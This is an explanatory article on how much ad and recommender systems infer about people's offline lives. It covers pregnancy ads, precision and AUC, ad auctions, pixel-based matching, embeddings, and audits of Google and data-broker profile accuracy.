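# How much deployed recommenders and ad systems predict about people's offline lives

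## What counts as predicting a person's offline life?

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos and products a person sees online, and advertising systems choose which ads. Companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok run both, and both work by estimating what a person will watch, click or buy. These estimates use data about people, including *offline facts*, which are facts about their lives away from the platform, such as where they live, what they buy in shops, and whether they are ill, married or expecting a child. A company can hold an offline fact without having predicted anything, so an ad that seems to reflect a private fact does not show that the company predicted it. Many people believe that platforms know them better than their families do, largely because of such ads.

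Pregnancy is the usual example of a prediction about someone's offline life. In 2017 Tanya O'Carroll, a Londoner who works in technology policy and human rights, learned she was pregnant. Within weeks, by her account in the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*, the ads in her Facebook feed had changed to ones about babies and motherhood. She had not yet told people in her private life, "and yet Facebook had already determined that I was pregnant", she said.

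Perhaps it had, but an ad for baby goods could have reached her in at least five ways, and only two of them involve predicting her pregnancy.

### Five routes to one ad

She might have told the platform by entering a due date in a form or posting the news to a few friends. Platforms ask for many such personal details. The FTC's *Examining the Data Practices of Social Media and Video Streaming Services* (2024) notes that a Facebook profile has fields for work, education, places lived and relationships. The report compiles what nine companies told the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, under compulsory orders.

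The platform may instead have recorded a pregnant woman's behaviour on its own service, such as her searches, her likes and the videos she watched to the end. Hayley Dawe, one of the women in the BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss*, joined many online groups about twins as soon as she learned she was expecting them. A platform that hosts such a group has a record of her joining it. That record is of her behaviour rather than her pregnancy, but an ad system can act on behaviour directly. It can show pram ads to people who watch pram videos without ever storing the word "pregnant".

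*Data linkage* means joining a record made elsewhere to a person's platform account. Suppose the person registers for a baby-gift list on a shop's website. The site may carry a tracking pixel, which is code that reports visitors' actions to an ad platform, or the shop may upload its customers' e-mail addresses for the platform to match against its accounts. Platforms can also get records from data brokers, which collect personal records from many sources and sell them. Of the companies the FTC studied that had an advertising business, most let advertisers upload customer lists, and most bought data sets from brokers and others.

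*Inference* means estimating a present or past offline fact that no available record contains. For example, a model might infer that a woman is pregnant, though she has told nobody and signed up for nothing, because her reading, sleeping and grocery habits have shifted to resemble those of women who turned out to be pregnant. The retailer Target's pregnancy score for its shoppers is the famous case.

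A *forecast* estimates an offline event before it happens. To forecast a pregnancy, a system would have to identify the woman before she conceived. Birth is a less clear case, because a system that has detected a pregnancy can forecast the birth with very little extra skill.

Using a fact about a person's offline life is linkage, not prediction, if a record available to the system already contained that fact, however uncanny the ad felt. The system makes a prediction when it has to infer or forecast the fact, and it then makes sense to ask how good the prediction was.

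Whether data counts as a prediction depends on exactly which fact it is used to establish. In *These Companies Know When You're Pregnant*, an investigation for the news site Gizmodo, Wodinsky and Barr (2022) found 32 US brokers selling audiences of pregnant people or maternity shoppers. Some brokers got the information from women who disclosed their pregnancy when signing up for a coupon site or an app. One offered an audience of 9.6 million buyers of pregnancy test kits. Another sold an audience of about four million devices whose owners had recently shopped for maternity clothes, according to location data from phone apps. Others modelled likely pregnancies from internal data. A purchase record shows that someone bought a test, but inferring a pregnancy from it is unreliable, since many tests come back negative. Cuebiq, a location-data company, offered 11 million Android owners who had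 visited maternity "destinations", but it explained that the tag meant shops selling children's clothes or toys. Inferring a pregnancy from those visits is even less reliable, because many people who aren't expecting a child also go to such shops.

European regulators classify data differently. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, divides data into provided, observed and inferred in its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020). According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon (2021), the final 2021 version kept that division. An uploaded customer list counts as provided data because the customer gave her address to the shop, while pixel reports and loyalty-card purchases count as observed. This scheme suits a law concerned with how data is obtained from people, but it is less useful for judging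 predictions because it splits linkage across two categories and has no separate category for forecasts.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular ad relied on existing records, and companies sometimes can't either. When the FTC asked where the attributes attached to users came from, some companies "could not, or would not" give the origin. The agency's summary often doesn't separate collected information from inferred information. For example, it says that most companies "collected or inferred" demographic information.

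### Measuring a guess

Suppose a system has to guess which of 10,000 people are pregnant, and 100 of them are. That 1% is the *base rate*, the share of a population for whom a fact is true. It is realistic for the United States, which has about 3.7 million births a year among some 330 million people, so a little under 1% of residents are pregnant at any moment. The system correctly identifies 90% of the pregnant people and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else as pregnant.

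| | Labelled pregnant | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not pregnant | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of people with the trait whom the system finds, here 90 of 100. *Precision* is the share of labelled people who have the trait, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. Roughly five labels in six are wrong, even though the system's two headline rates both sound excellent, because 5% of a very large group is more people than 90% of a very small one. *Lift* is how many times more common the trait is among the people the system selects than in the whole population. Here the trait occurs in 15.4% of the selected people and 1% of the population, so the lift is about 15.

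Overall accuracy is no help. The system is right about 9,495 people, or 95%. A system that labels nobody is right about 99%.

Researchers often also report the *AUC* (or AUROC), the chance that a model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For a random pair of people from the table, one pregnant and one not, the chance that only the pregnant person carries the label is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. In another 14% of pairs, both people carry it or neither does, and a coin flip ranks half of those correctly. The AUC is therefore 0.855 + 0.07 = 0.925.

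A real study reported almost the same score. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained models at Apple on Apple Watch and iPhone data to identify the weeks that fell within a pregnancy or the month after it. They had data on 430 pregnancies and used 24,225 women under 50 as controls. Their best combination of models reached an AUC of 0.921. NDTV's headline was *Apple's New AI Model Can Detect Pregnancy With 92% Accuracy*, and Fox News told readers that the system "correctly predicted pregnancy in 92% of cases". An AUC of 0.921 means that the model ranks a random pregnancy week above a random other week about 92 times in 100, which supports neither claim. As the table shows, a system with a score like that can still be wrong about most of the people it labels.

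The algebra shows what is missing. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give a form of Bayes' rule that comes to this:

$$\text{precision} = 1 - (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \frac{\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{share of people labelled}}$$

With the numbers above, that is 1 − 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.0585, or about 0.154. They also prove that AUC equals one minus the false-alarm rate averaged over cut-offs set at the score of each person who has the trait. This formula does not include the base rate. If half the population were pregnant, as might be the case among visitors to an antenatal clinic's website, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would rise to 95% and lift would fall below 2, but the AUC would not change.

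AUC can still be a useful measure for rare traits. McDermott and colleagues dispute the widespread belief that it is a bad one, and they find it sensible for comparing models before anyone has chosen a use for them. Once there is a use, the relative harm of false positives and false negatives also matters, and AUC doesn't account for it.

### Why a mostly wrong label still sells

A false alarm costs an advertiser very little. In an example with invented prices but a real payment structure, a pram maker pays one cent per viewer and earns an average of 20 cents from each pregnant woman who sees its ad and nothing from anyone else. Showing the ad to all 10,000 people costs $100 and brings in $20. Showing it to only the 585 labelled people costs $5.85 and brings in $18. Although 495 of those 585 views are wasted, using the label turns an $80 loss into a $12 profit, because pregnant women make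 up a larger share of the labelled group than of the full 10,000. Advertisers call this improvement lift.

A thriving market in a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is true. The listings that Wodinsky and Barr collected covered some 2.9 billion profiles of US residents labelled "actively pregnant" or "shopping for maternity products", nearly nine for every person in the country. The reporters note that the lists overlap heavily, so the total proves little about any single list. But one broker offered a list of 17 million iPhone and iPad users "likely to have a baby in the next year". The US has 3.7 million births a year, so even if the list had included both parents of every newborn, more than half the people on it would not have had a baby that year, though it might still have been worth buying for a pram maker.

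The consequences of errors in the list depend on who uses it. Lawyers told Wodinsky and Barr that prosecutors in states with abortion bans could buy broker data on pregnancies, though the privacy experts they asked knew of no case in which state or local police had done so. If an investigator used this list, 495 of the 585 people on it would be wrongly suspected.

Pregnancy labels can also hurt the women they describe, especially when a label that was right becomes wrong. A first-person essay in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) describes free baby formula and nappies arriving in the post from about the sixth week of a pregnancy. The writer miscarried in the tenth week, but the marketing continued for five years, matched to the age the child would have been. Dawe lost both twins, marked pregnancy ads on Facebook as spam, and was still seeing them three weeks later. Arturo Bejar, a former senior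 Meta employee who left in 2021, told the BBC that the spam button "was not connected to anything". Meta replied that its systems "aren't perfect" and that it was still refining them. Any precision figure should state when it was measured, because a pregnancy label that was right in week eight may be wrong by week twelve even if the system hasn't changed.

### Which evidence counts for what

The best evidence comes from checking a platform's actual outputs against *ground truth*, the independently known answer. For pregnancy, a researcher could find people to whom a platform has assigned an interest in "baby, kids and maternity" (a real category in the FTC's findings) and ask whether they are pregnant. This measures one label's precision, the share of labeled people who are pregnant, in one sample at one time. Measuring recall, the share of pregnant people who have the label, also requires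 asking people without it. The check has to match the claim, since a grandmother can fit that category without being pregnant. Even a careful audit of this kind won't show whether the platform inferred the fact or bought it.

Internal documents, sworn testimony, and answers to compulsory orders, like those in the FTC's study, can show which data a company joined, which traits it tried to estimate, and occasionally how well its own tests went. They establish that companies have ways to make these estimates, but they are weak evidence of accuracy. A document may also describe a plan that never shipped or a capability that a sales team exaggerated. This evidence also goes out of date, and the FTC sent its orders in December 2020.

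Researchers' own models show what someone *could* infer from a kind of data, not what any platform does infer. In the Apple study, for example, participants agreed to share watch readings and health surveys with a research project, and no ad system took part. Erturk and colleagues labelled pregnancies from the participants' own reports, counted weeks in the ninth month as well as the second, and wrote that one of the two models in the winning combination "is not designed to forecast future health states". The result is evidence that pregnancy can be inferred from this kind of data, but it is little evidence about the early, secret weeks that make the ad stories striking. It also doesn't set an upper limit on what platforms can infer, because an ad company without heart-rate data may still have search histories.

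The question about existing records also applies to research. One of the Apple models identified the wearer's sex with an AUC of 0.999, but some of its inputs came from algorithms that already use the wearer's age and sex, and the researchers acknowledge that this information may have leaked into the model. A separate model that used optical pulse readings scored 0.997, so leakage probably explains little of the result.

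Anecdotes are the weakest evidence, but most public belief comes from them. O'Carroll's story fits all five routes. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that an advertiser paid to reach every woman in her late twenties, although the sudden change she describes counts somewhat against this. People notice baby ads more once they have a reason to, and they rarely tell reporters about pram ads they saw when they weren't pregnant. Anecdotes are better at showing failure. One woman receiving nappy samples for years after a miscarriage proves that stale labels occur, though not how often.

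Lawsuits mix these kinds of evidence. O'Carroll sued Meta in 2022, and the case ended in 2025 with an agreement that Facebook would stop using her data to target ads at her. Meta said it disagreed with her claims. The dispute was over whether such ads count as direct marketing, to which people in Britain have a right to object, and no court ruled on how the baby ads reached her. In February 2024 a US federal judge let the FTC's suit against the data broker Kochava go ahead, holding that the agency had "alleged facts sufficient" to show that Kochava's data sales harm consumers. This ruling didn't establish that the allegations were true, because at that stage a court assumes they are and asks whether they would add up to a violation. A complaint may still quote a company's own emails and reports, and those quotations deserve the same weight as internal documents, though a party to the case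 selected them.

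## What do ad and recommendation models compute about a person?

Ad and recommendation models mostly compute how likely a person is to click, buy or view something. A pregnancy, an illness or a divorce matters only to the extent that it changes those probabilities. The calculation is easiest to follow for a single ad slot on Instagram, which Meta owns.

### One ad slot, step by step

Suppose a woman who has been watching pram videos opens Instagram, and her feed has a slot for an ad. Instagram says its system first gathers the ads whose advertisers chose an audience that includes her. An advertiser can choose people by age, location or interests, upload a list of its customers, or ask for a "lookalike" audience of people who resemble those customers.

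These ads then compete in an auction, and the one with the highest "total value" wins. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) gives the formula that is publicly known:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, and Meta's software often chooses it within the advertiser's budget. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will take that action. Ad quality is a score based partly on how often people hide the ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) quotes earlier Facebook documentation in which the action rate described users in general and the personal prediction was part of ad quality.

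Suppose three ads compete for the slot, with invented numbers:

| Ad | Bid | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pram | $30 per purchase | 0.10% | 3.0¢ | 0.5¢ | 3.5¢ |
| Running shoes | 50¢ per click | 3.0% | 1.5¢ | 1.0¢ | 2.5¢ |
| Bank account | $60 per new account | 0.03% | 1.8¢ | 0.2¢ | 2.0¢ |

The pram ad's rate combines two predictions, a 2% chance that she clicks and a 5% chance that she buys once she has clicked. The pram ad wins although the bank bid twice as much. Facebook tells advertisers that a relevant ad "could win an auction against ads with higher bids", according to documentation quoted in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019). *Close Enough* (2022) describes a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the minimum it needed to win. Here the pram maker pays about 2 cents for the view, because 2 cents plus its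 ad's quality score would have matched the shoe ad's total.

If the same slot goes to a neighbour who has never watched a pram video, and whose predicted chance of buying a pram is 0.01%, the pram ad's total value falls to 0.8 cents and she sees the shoes instead. The two women see different ads only because their predicted chances of buying a pram differ, and even the first woman's chance is just one in a thousand. To show her the pram ad, the system only had to rate her a likelier customer than most people, even if the ad feels to her like a confident judgement that she is pregnant.

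Google's search ads work similarly. According to Google's *The ad auction*, an ad's rank depends partly on the bid, the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, and the context of the search.

After the ad appears, the system records a click as 1 and no click as 0. If the woman buys the pram on the shop's website, the shop's tracking pixel reports a *conversion*, the industry's word for an action that an advertiser wants. Engineers use these outcomes as labels to train the next version of the model. A standard training penalty is −ln(*p*) when the action happens and −ln(1 − *p*) when it doesn't, where *p* is the predicted probability. When *p* is 0.001, the penalty is 6.9 for a purchase and 0.001 for a non-purchase, so the rare purchases have a large influence on what the model learns. Meta (2025) describes clicks and conversions as "very sparse" among the billions of daily interactions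 between users and ads.

When a woman buys a pram, the model's label doesn't include whether she was pregnant, and it would be the same if she had bought the pram for her sister. A purchase away from the platform is an offline fact, so a conversion estimate is a forecast of an offline fact, but a narrow one about one product and one ad.

### How the purchase gets back to her account

Meta can use the shop's report for training only if it can tell who made the purchase. The shop has the visitor's browser and perhaps an e-mail address, which Meta has to match to an account. Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025) publicly describes this matching in detail. It is a court filing for Facebook users who allege that Meta collected their communications with hospitals and clinics without consent, a case discussed in the section on health. The filing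 gives one side's account and is partly redacted, but it cites sworn testimony, Meta's written answers and expert reports on Meta's code and data.

According to the plaintiffs, a page with Meta's pixel places a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser, on the visitor's device. The pixel then sends Meta details of the visit, such as the page's address or the text of a button the visitor pressed. It also sends information that helps identify the visitor, including cookies, device identifiers and the IP address, which is the number of the visitor's internet connection. A matching system compares these identifiers with Meta's user records. It can also use contact details that the website supplies and a browser "fingerprint", the combination of settings that distinguishes one browser from another. When the system finds a match, it attaches the person's Facebook ID to the data the pixel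 sent.

The contact details are sent in hashed form. A hash function turns an e-mail address into a string of characters that is always the same for that address and is hard to turn back into it. Meta doesn't need to reverse the hash, because it can hash the addresses it already has for its users and look for an identical string. In a written answer that the plaintiffs quote, Meta acknowledged that it "may use hashed information transmitted with event data" to match events to user IDs. A witness speaking for the company testified that "Meta is great at identifying its users".

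Some of these matches are much more reliable than others. A hashed e-mail address usually belongs to one person, but a household or an office may share an IP address. Matching mainly by IP address can therefore involve guessing whose activity it was, and could record a husband's visit to a clinic's website under his wife's account.

Companies have also had to find new ways to collect this data as browsers and phones blocked the old ones. Many browsers now block "third-party" cookies, which belong to a company other than the site being visited. The plaintiffs say that after 2018 Meta redesigned its cookies so that they appeared to belong to the site. Apps send reports through software development kits, which do the same job as a pixel on a web page, and advertisers can also send reports from their own servers. Instagram describes the use of these reports in general terms, saying that the estimated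 action rate may take account of activity "on and off Meta technologies".

### What a feed predicts

A feed recommender does a similar calculation without the bid. X (2026), in the description published with the code for its For You feed, gives the score of a post as

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

and lists 15 actions whose probabilities the model predicts. They include liking, replying, watching a video and lingering on a post. Blocking the author and reporting the post have negative weights.

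The weights given to each predicted action strongly affect how posts rank. When Twitter (now X) released an earlier version of its code in 2023, a file in the release suggested that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. With those weights, a post that a user has a 10% chance of liking, a 1% chance of retweeting and a 0.5% chance of replying to scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.195. A second post with chances of 20%, 2% and 0.1% scores 0.147 and ranks lower, although the user is twice as likely to like it. A feed full of posts that start arguments may therefore reflect the weights more than the person reading it.

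Meta's *Ranking and content* reports that Facebook's feed uses thousands of signals and over 100 prediction models. The models it uses most predict, for example, whether a person will click on a post, share it or spend time on its comments. Meta also surveys people on whether a post was "worth your time" and predicts their answers. These predictions are all about how someone will behave on Facebook or feel about a post there.

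### How a model can use a divorce it has no word for

To predict a person's actions on any post or ad, a model needs a compact summary of their past behaviour, a list of numbers called a *user embedding*. In X's system, one part of the model turns a user's history into an embedding, and another turns each post into an embedding of the same length. To find posts that suit the user, the system multiplies each number in the user's embedding by the matching number in a post's embedding and adds up the results.

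If embeddings had only two numbers, a user at (0.9, −0.2) and a pram video at (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. The same user and a fishing video at (−0.1, 0.9) would score −0.27, so the pram video is the better candidate. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Training adjusts them until they predict actions well, without an engineer deciding what each one means. People who behave alike end up with similar embeddings.

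This is how a model can exploit a divorce without a variable for marital status. Suppose that 4% of people who are getting divorced click on an ad for one-bedroom flats, against 0.5% of everyone else. Suppose also that some pattern of behaviour, say a run of videos about family law and a sudden end to likes on one particular account, is common enough among divorcing people that 20% of those who show it are getting divorced. If the pattern matters to the click only because of the divorce, then

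$$P(\text{click} \mid \text{pattern}) = 0.2 \times 4\% + 0.8 \times 0.5\% = 1.2\%$$

A model trained only on clicks will predict a click rate of about 1.2% for people with this pattern, more than twice the rate for people who aren't divorcing. They will therefore see the ad for flats more often, although four in five of them are not getting divorced. The model doesn't need to estimate that 20% of them are divorcing, and nobody could work out that figure from the 1.2% alone, because people moving to another city for a job might click just as often. The same arithmetic applies to an illness that changes when people sleep or what they read.

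The embedding may contain enough information to identify many divorcing people, but to extract it, someone would have to train a second model on people whose marital history is known. The section on purchases covers tests of whether life events can be found in embeddings.

Outside research provides some evidence that ad delivery follows personal traits the advertiser didn't ask for. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* cites an earlier study in which the image in a Facebook ad skewed its audience by gender and race. Neither market effects nor users' interactions with the ads could explain the skew. The gender skew needn't involve inference, because users give Facebook their gender when they sign up. They aren't asked for their race, so the racial skew more likely comes from a correlate of race.

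### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Older systems relied on quantities that engineers chose by hand. *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (2013) describes one that estimated an action rate from past rates for the ad, its advertiser and the advertiser's category, then multiplied it by the advertiser's target cost per action to get a base bid. Models of user behaviour used hand-made summaries such as days since someone's last visit.

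Newer models take the user's history itself as input, in order. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a two-stage design. First, a large transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, processes thousands of a user's past events ahead of time and stores an embedding. This stage uses no information about any particular ad, so the same embedding can be used for all of them. When an ad slot comes up, a faster model combines the embedding with the person's latest actions and each candidate ad. It can give more weight to past actions that are relevant to the ad, so an old pram video might count for a lot when the model evaluates a pram ad but not when it evaluates a bank ad.

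Meta also found that a mixture of views, clicks and conversions predicted better than a history of only one kind of action. This gives companies a reason to keep weaker signals, such as views and clicks, as well as purchases. Meta says GEM, the large ad model it uses to train hundreds of smaller ones, still takes in older kinds of information, such as age and location, alongside the sequence of events.

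The models have grown very large. Meta (2026) describes an ad-ranking model for Instagram with around a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It returns results in roughly a tenth of a second, and to save time it processes the user's history once per request instead of once per ad. The computing used to train GEM grew fourfold in 12 months, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026).

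What all this bought, by the company's own figures, is a few percent more conversions:

| Change | Reported gain in conversions |
|---|---|
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | 5% on Instagram, 3% on Facebook Feed |
| Larger ranking model, since late 2025 | 3% on Instagram, for targeted users |
| Two-stage user model and related changes | 6% on Instagram, 3% on Facebook, cumulatively |

*LLaTTE* (2026) reports that the two-stage design produced a 4.3% gain on Facebook Feed and Reels. Because the two-stage model is part of GEM, these gains overlap and can't be added together. A 6% gain is worth a lot of money to a company of Meta's size. Among people like the woman in the example, it would raise the rate of pram purchases from 100 in 100,000 to 106. Meta reports that performance improves with the logarithm of computing power, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing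 power by the same factor. It sees no sign of the trend levelling off.

None of these figures measures how much information a model holds about people's offline lives. A model that predicts purchases better probably encodes more about people's circumstances in its embeddings, but a 6% rise in conversions could also come from better modeling of the ads.

*LUMOS* (Nigam, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model deployed at Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports platform, and trained on records of 250 million users. It takes up to 360 days of a user's activity, a few demographic facts and the calendar of sporting events, and forecasts 13 kinds of behaviour for each of the next seven days. These include whether the user will leave or come back and how long their average session will last.

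The model has an advantage over a language model predicting the next word, because the calendar of fixtures is known in advance. A forecast for the day of a cricket final can draw on what the user did during last year's final. Compared with the company's existing models for particular tasks, the new model raised AUC by 0.025 on average for yes-or-no predictions and cut the percentage error of numerical ones by 4.6%. In a live trial, daily active users rose by 3.15%.

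These forecasts concern behaviour inside the service, and Dream11 can check them all within a week. The model receives a day without activity as a row of zeros, whether the user was in hospital, had a new baby or had lost interest in cricket. It also produces an embedding of 512 numbers for each user, which other models can take as input. High accuracy on next week's sessions wouldn't establish how much information the embedding contains about a hospital stay.

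### From chosen audiences to automatic ones

People who look up what Facebook has on them see a list of topics, such as "Parenting". *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (2018) describes these "ad preferences" as interests inferred from a person's activity on Facebook and elsewhere. Advertisers could choose an audience by these labels, so a label might be the only reason an ad was eligible for someone's feed. The list leaves out most of what the ranking model uses, including the person's embedding.

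Companies also still make guesses about users that a person can read. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, by the developer Mehmet Aras, describes a step in X's published code that can attach a guess at the viewer's gender, with a confidence score, to a request for the feed. The released code doesn't show what the guess is for. This is one developer's reading, but he gives the file and line for each claim.

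Meta has been moving advertisers away from labels. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) attributes the shift to pressures including Apple's limits on tracking and legal settlements over discrimination in job and housing ads. Meta removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. It also introduced Advantage+ Audiences, which lets advertisers leave the choice of audience to Meta's software. The software uses past conversions, browsing and the ad interactions of people it classifies as similar.

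Castleman and Korolova audited Facebook's user controls in early 2024. They recruited 201 Facebook users, 110 with young children and 91 who were interested in fitness and had dieted. The participants submitted 3,868 ads from their feeds in three rounds about a week apart. The researchers asked a random half to mark "See less" for parenting or for body weight control, and 74 people did so. Participants who had seen no ads on their topic also visited relevant advertisers' websites that carried Meta's pixel, such as those of Pampers and Noom. The researchers then scored each ad as related (1), somewhat related (0.5) or unrelated (0).

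| Average share of related ads | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, control group | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, control group | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective. That conclusion is a little too strong. On both topics, people who used the control did better on average than those who didn't, and with so few participants the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It does show that "See less" falls far short of blocking a topic, since the share of diet ads tripled for people who had asked for fewer of them.

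Linkage may also have contributed to the jump in diet ads. Of the 91 people in that group, 79 had been sent to the advertisers' websites, and their ads changed within two weeks. But the researchers didn't randomise those visits, so other causes could explain part of the rise.

In their last test, Castleman and Korolova examined Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices for ads offering things available only in one area, such as a local event or a house for sale. For 67% of these ads, the notice listed nothing more specific than the United States, age, gender and language. The notice mentioned an interest for another 17% and some online activity for 16%. Something not listed in the notices had narrowed the audience for these local ads. Automated selection is a plausible explanation, but Castleman and Korolova can't confirm it because Meta doesn't disclose which ads use Advantage+. The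 notice would look the same if an advertiser had manually chosen the whole country and left the rest to the auction.

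## How accurate are the profiles that platforms and data brokers hold?

Researchers can check the labels in a stored profile, unlike an embedding, by asking the person they describe. In audits of this kind, accuracy ranges from 94% for the gender Google lists for its users to no better than chance for the gender many data brokers attach to a browser. Much of this variation arises because people stated some of the labels themselves, while companies guessed others.

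### Age and gender

Google used to show any visitor to its Ad Settings page an age and gender for them. Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*, recruited 501 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants pasted in the contents of the page and stated their real age and gender. The survey ran in October 2014 and produced 481 usable answers. The page showed one set of guesses from Google's own services and another from its ad network across the web. The ad network did as follows:

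| | Right | Wrong | No guess | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logged in | 74% | 8% | 18% | 90% |
| Gender, logged out | 21% | 5% | 74% | 81% |
| Age bracket, logged in | 65% | 16% | 18% | 80% |
| Age bracket, logged out | 11% | 11% | 79% | 50% |

In the same table, Google's results for logged-out people look poor or good depending on whether the people it made no guess about are counted. It identified the gender of only 21% of logged-out people, but about four in five of its guesses were right, though it made only 22. Google's own services made no guess for anyone who was logged out.

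Some of the accuracy for logged-in people may come from birth dates and genders they entered in their Google accounts rather than from prediction. The survey compares the displayed values with the truth but doesn't separate these entries from Google's guesses. Tschantz and colleagues also could not tell whether Google used the displayed values to target ads.

A later audit, *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2024), covers more traits. The researchers paid 154 people in 25 countries to install a browser extension that retrieved their profiles from Google, Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn. Participants then marked each trait that Google listed for them as right or wrong.

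| Trait listed by Google | People | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 126 | 94% |
| Age | 135 | 84% |
| Parental status | 123 | 73% |
| Education | 92 | 68% |
| Home ownership | 116 | 66% |
| Relationship status | 117 | 62% |
| Job industry | 76 | 59% |
| Company size | 96 | 58% |

Accuracy falls sharply after gender and age, the two traits that people often give Google when they sign up. The lower figures also lack a base rate. Google's home-ownership label has only two values, homeowner and renter, so a coin flip would score 50%. Three quarters of the participants were 35 or younger, and a rule that called every one of them a childless renter might have done as well as Google did. (Platforms use separate systems to restrict accounts by age, which have a section of their own below.)

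Data brokers usually don't have people's accounts to draw on, so many work from cookies. They guess that a browser belongs to a woman if it has visited make-up sites, or to an older person if it has visited retirement sites. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers. In most tests, they matched the brokers' cookies to members of a survey panel and checked the brokers' guesses against the members' answers. In another, they asked six ad-buying platforms, which combine broker data with their own software for choosing websites, to show a charity's ad to Australian men aged 25 to 54.

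| Audience | Average precision | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Men aged 25–54 | 24% | 26.5% | 0.9 |
| Aged 18–24 | 11% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Aged 25–34 | 26% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Interested in sports | 87% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Interested in travel | 73% | 56% | 1.3 |
| Interested in fitness | 82% | 48% | 1.7 |
| Men aged 25–54, through buying platforms | 59% | 26.5% | 2.2 |

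Only three of the 14 brokers tested on gender beat 50%, and the worst was right 26% of the time. The low scores are more likely to reflect a sample that wasn't half men than labels that were systematically wrong, since anyone could reverse a label that was usually wrong and get a fairly good one. The 50% benchmark comes from figures on internet users in general, so if women outnumbered men on the panel, a random draw would have scored below 50% too.

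The comparison for men aged 25 to 54 has a similar problem. For most of the brokers, the test covered men aged 25 to 44, who would make up about 18% of internet users by the study's age figures, so 24% is modestly better than chance. The finding that broker data did worse than random selection is therefore probably too harsh. The numbers do support the conclusion that many audiences were close to random and that a buyer couldn't tell in advance which ones.

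The buying platforms did much better, reaching the right men between 40% and 72% of the time. They could target men by choosing websites with mostly male readers as well as by using data about individuals. Their accuracy was also measured differently, using a Nielsen audience-measurement service that relies partly on Facebook data, so that test checked one company's profiles against another's.

Shared devices may cause some of the errors. The brokers' "male" label was right 51% of the time in households without children and 37% of the time in households with children. Neumann and colleagues suggest that larger households share computers, so one cookie records several people's browsing. The gap would also appear if most of the parents in the panel were mothers. Tschantz and colleagues asked their participants about shared computers and accounts and found that sharing had no significant effect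 on Google's accuracy, but few of the participants shared.

### Attaching a true record to the wrong person

A profile can also be wrong because a broker has joined a correct record to someone else's device. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, studied campaigns aimed at people who choose software for their employers. Brokers' ready-made audiences of such people, some built from lists of named prospects, reached the right people no more often than random prospecting did, partly because established profiles had been attached to the wrong online identifiers. Data that publishers held about their own readers, such as demographics and the subject of the page, did better than both the brokers' audiences and random prospecting.

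Linking records can produce errors even when every record is correct, because a wrong match adds one person's information to someone else's profile.

Brokers' attempts to link records to a person fail more often for some people than for others. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) reports five field tests with 15 brokers. People with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be right. Differences between brokers, including their profiling methods, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. The study links successful profiling to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own. Tucker also told a seminar that the price of the data had no correlation with its accuracy (reported by Klein in *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew*).

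Researchers can use voter records to check brokers' data on people who would never join a survey panel. *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, 2022) examined one service of one broker and found that the broker had no record or the wrong age for about one in three white voters and one in two Hispanic voters in North Carolina. Audits that recruit online probably overstate the quality of brokers' data, because their participants spend a lot of time on the internet.

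### The facts that Facebook got from brokers

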